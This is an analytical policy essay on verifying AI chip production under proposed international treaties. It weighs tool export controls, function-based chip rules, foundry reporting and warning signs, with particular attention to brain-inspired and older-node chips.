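Some researchers have proposed international treaties to limit dangerous AI development, and their proposals assume that very few chip factories matter. These treaties would need a fuller record of chip production than export controls do, because each country would want to know that the others had no secret supply.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) reports that fewer than two dozen facilities can make chips at 14 nm or below. It suggests that an international group monitor production there and follow each wafer through cutting and packaging. If any chips went missing, the last company to hold them would be responsible. A directory would list each finished chip and its owner.

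A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), assumes even fewer factories. It says most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably runs at only two or three plants. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise refer to "only a handful of fabs" and think monitoring them would be technically sufficient today. They expect factory controls to weaken as dangerous AI requires less computing power, because small secret factories would become feasible. Good AI chips at older nodes would cause a similar problem even without secret factories, because a country could make them for a few weeks at a plant that openly makes car chips.

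The number of plants alone wouldn't make inspection impossible. According to the draft treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits for chip factories, and these methods would work at 40 nm as well as at 5 nm. Inspecting more plants would cost more, and more companies would have to let inspectors see their trade secrets.

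Inspectors would find it harder to recognise AI chips. According to the draft treaty, they could identify current ones by features such as a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. NorthPole and the DF1000 have such circuits but no HBM, and Darwin3 has neither. A memristor crossbar multiplies matrices but looks more like a block of memory than a GPU's arithmetic unit. The draft acknowledges that designs will change and leaves the exact definitions to an annex.

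How much the treaty disrupted other industries would depend on these definitions. The draft would stop AI chip production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. If its definition of AI chips were too broad, the ban could cover the RRAM microcontrollers used in ordinary devices, but a definition that relied on HBM would miss every brain-inspired chip described here.

Inspectors also need to know about new plants. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests detecting them by tracking sales of lithography machines, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes also restricting materials such as silicon wafers. Both measures work best for advanced factories that haven't been built yet. Mature-node plants already have their machines, and their owners can buy wafers for ordinary products.

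Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty and verification proposals. Six would track chip production, but only three include factory inspections and only two include export controls on factory equipment. Tracking works well when nearly all AI chips are made at known plants, so most of the proposals would need additional measures if chips made on older processes became competitive.

The draft treaty would also restrict research on making AI chips and on designing faster or more efficient ones, including much of the work on brain-inspired chips. According to an estimate in the draft treaty, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, which would make it easier for inspectors to monitor them. That estimate looks too low if it includes chip research, since ETO found 14,387 chip research papers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences alone over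 six years.

### Four possible responses

Governments could respond to this risk in four main ways.

| Response | Cost | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider tool controls | High: lost sales and disputes with allies | Any chip that needs the controlled tools, including those made in China | Fewer chips for cars and appliances; more demand for Chinese tools |
| Rules based on a chip's function | Moderate: testing and regular updates | Exports and production abroad, at any node | Designs that stay just below the limits |
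| Reporting by foundries | Low to moderate: record-keeping and checks | Foundries in cooperating countries | Possible leaks of customers' secrets |
| Waiting for stated warning signs | Low at first | None until a sign appears | A risk of acting too late |

Of these measures, only wider tool controls, such as those in the MATCH Act, could limit production inside China without Chinese cooperation. The draft treaty gives a good reason to control tools more strictly than chips. An AI chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. The draft would therefore approve most chip sales between members but require its executive council to agree before a member could transfer chipmaking equipment.

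The main objection to tool controls is that they encourage the alternatives they are meant to prevent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that any further controls on computing would probably give rivals more reason to build their own hardware and software. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones allow evasion. A ban on immersion machines would encourage brain-inspired chips particularly directly, because it would make designs that don't need those machines more valuable.

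Rules based on function would avoid the unsettled question of whether a chip counts as brain-inspired. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) notes that research communities use "neuromorphic" to mean different things. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that technical definitions of AI chips are always imperfect but still workable, and gives the American chip rule as an example.

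A better rule for these chips would be based on how fast they run a standard language model and how many are needed to hold it. This test would treat chips the same whether they compute with pulses, analog currents or ordinary arithmetic, and it would exempt most chips for earphones and sensors. Independent laboratories could run the test, and the United States already requires independent testing for some chip sales to China. A company might try to lower its chip's score by supplying poor software, so the laboratories would need to be able to improve the software. The rule would still have little effect on chips that never leave China.

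Foundry reporting would give governments information without stopping shipments. For each large order, a foundry could report the customer, the number of wafers, the size of the chips and the amount of memory on them. Customs records are a poor substitute because they put GPUs and washing-machine controllers in the same trade category, integrated circuits. Ansari considers a registry of AI chips feasible in the near term, and foundry reports could supply some of its data.

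Reporting wouldn't cover SMIC unless China agreed to take part, and it might miss a memristor order of a few dozen wafers. Sastry and colleagues also warn that information collected for governance could leak to commercial or foreign rivals. Even so, reporting is probably the best first step because it costs much less than a tool ban and would help governments see whether stronger measures had become necessary.

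### Warning signs

Sastry and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of controlled technologies. These reviews would be more useful if governments said in advance what evidence would change their policy. Companies could then plan for the change, and officials would find it harder to ignore the evidence or overreact to a headline.

The signs have to appear early enough for a response to work. The MATCH Act would probably take 18 months to two years to seriously affect production. Building controls into the chips would take longer. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If governments waited until brain-inspired chips filled data centres, their response would take effect several years too late.

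Five developments would justify a response:

- A spiking or memristor chip runs a language model with at least several billion weights at close to a GPU's accuracy. Governments should then include such chips in function-based tests.
- A foundry offers memristors with several reliable levels per cell as a standard product and publishes their yield and retention. This would be a good time to start reporting at that node.
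- A cloud company orders thousands of mature-node wafers for AI chips. The order would show that a buyer considers the technology competitive.
- Developers train a large model from the beginning on brain-inspired hardware. Controls on GPUs would then lose much of their remaining influence over training.
- A Chinese immersion machine works reliably in volume production. Governments would have to reconsider how much their tool controls could still achieve.

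For the two signs that involve running or training a language model, the evidence should come from complete systems, including converters, external memory and servers. Otherwise, claims such as Peking University's 478-fold speed-up could lead governments to respond to a chip that can't run a language model. Governments should also watch for conventional chips made at older nodes. A list limited to brain-inspired chips would have missed the DF1000, the strongest competitor among the five cases.
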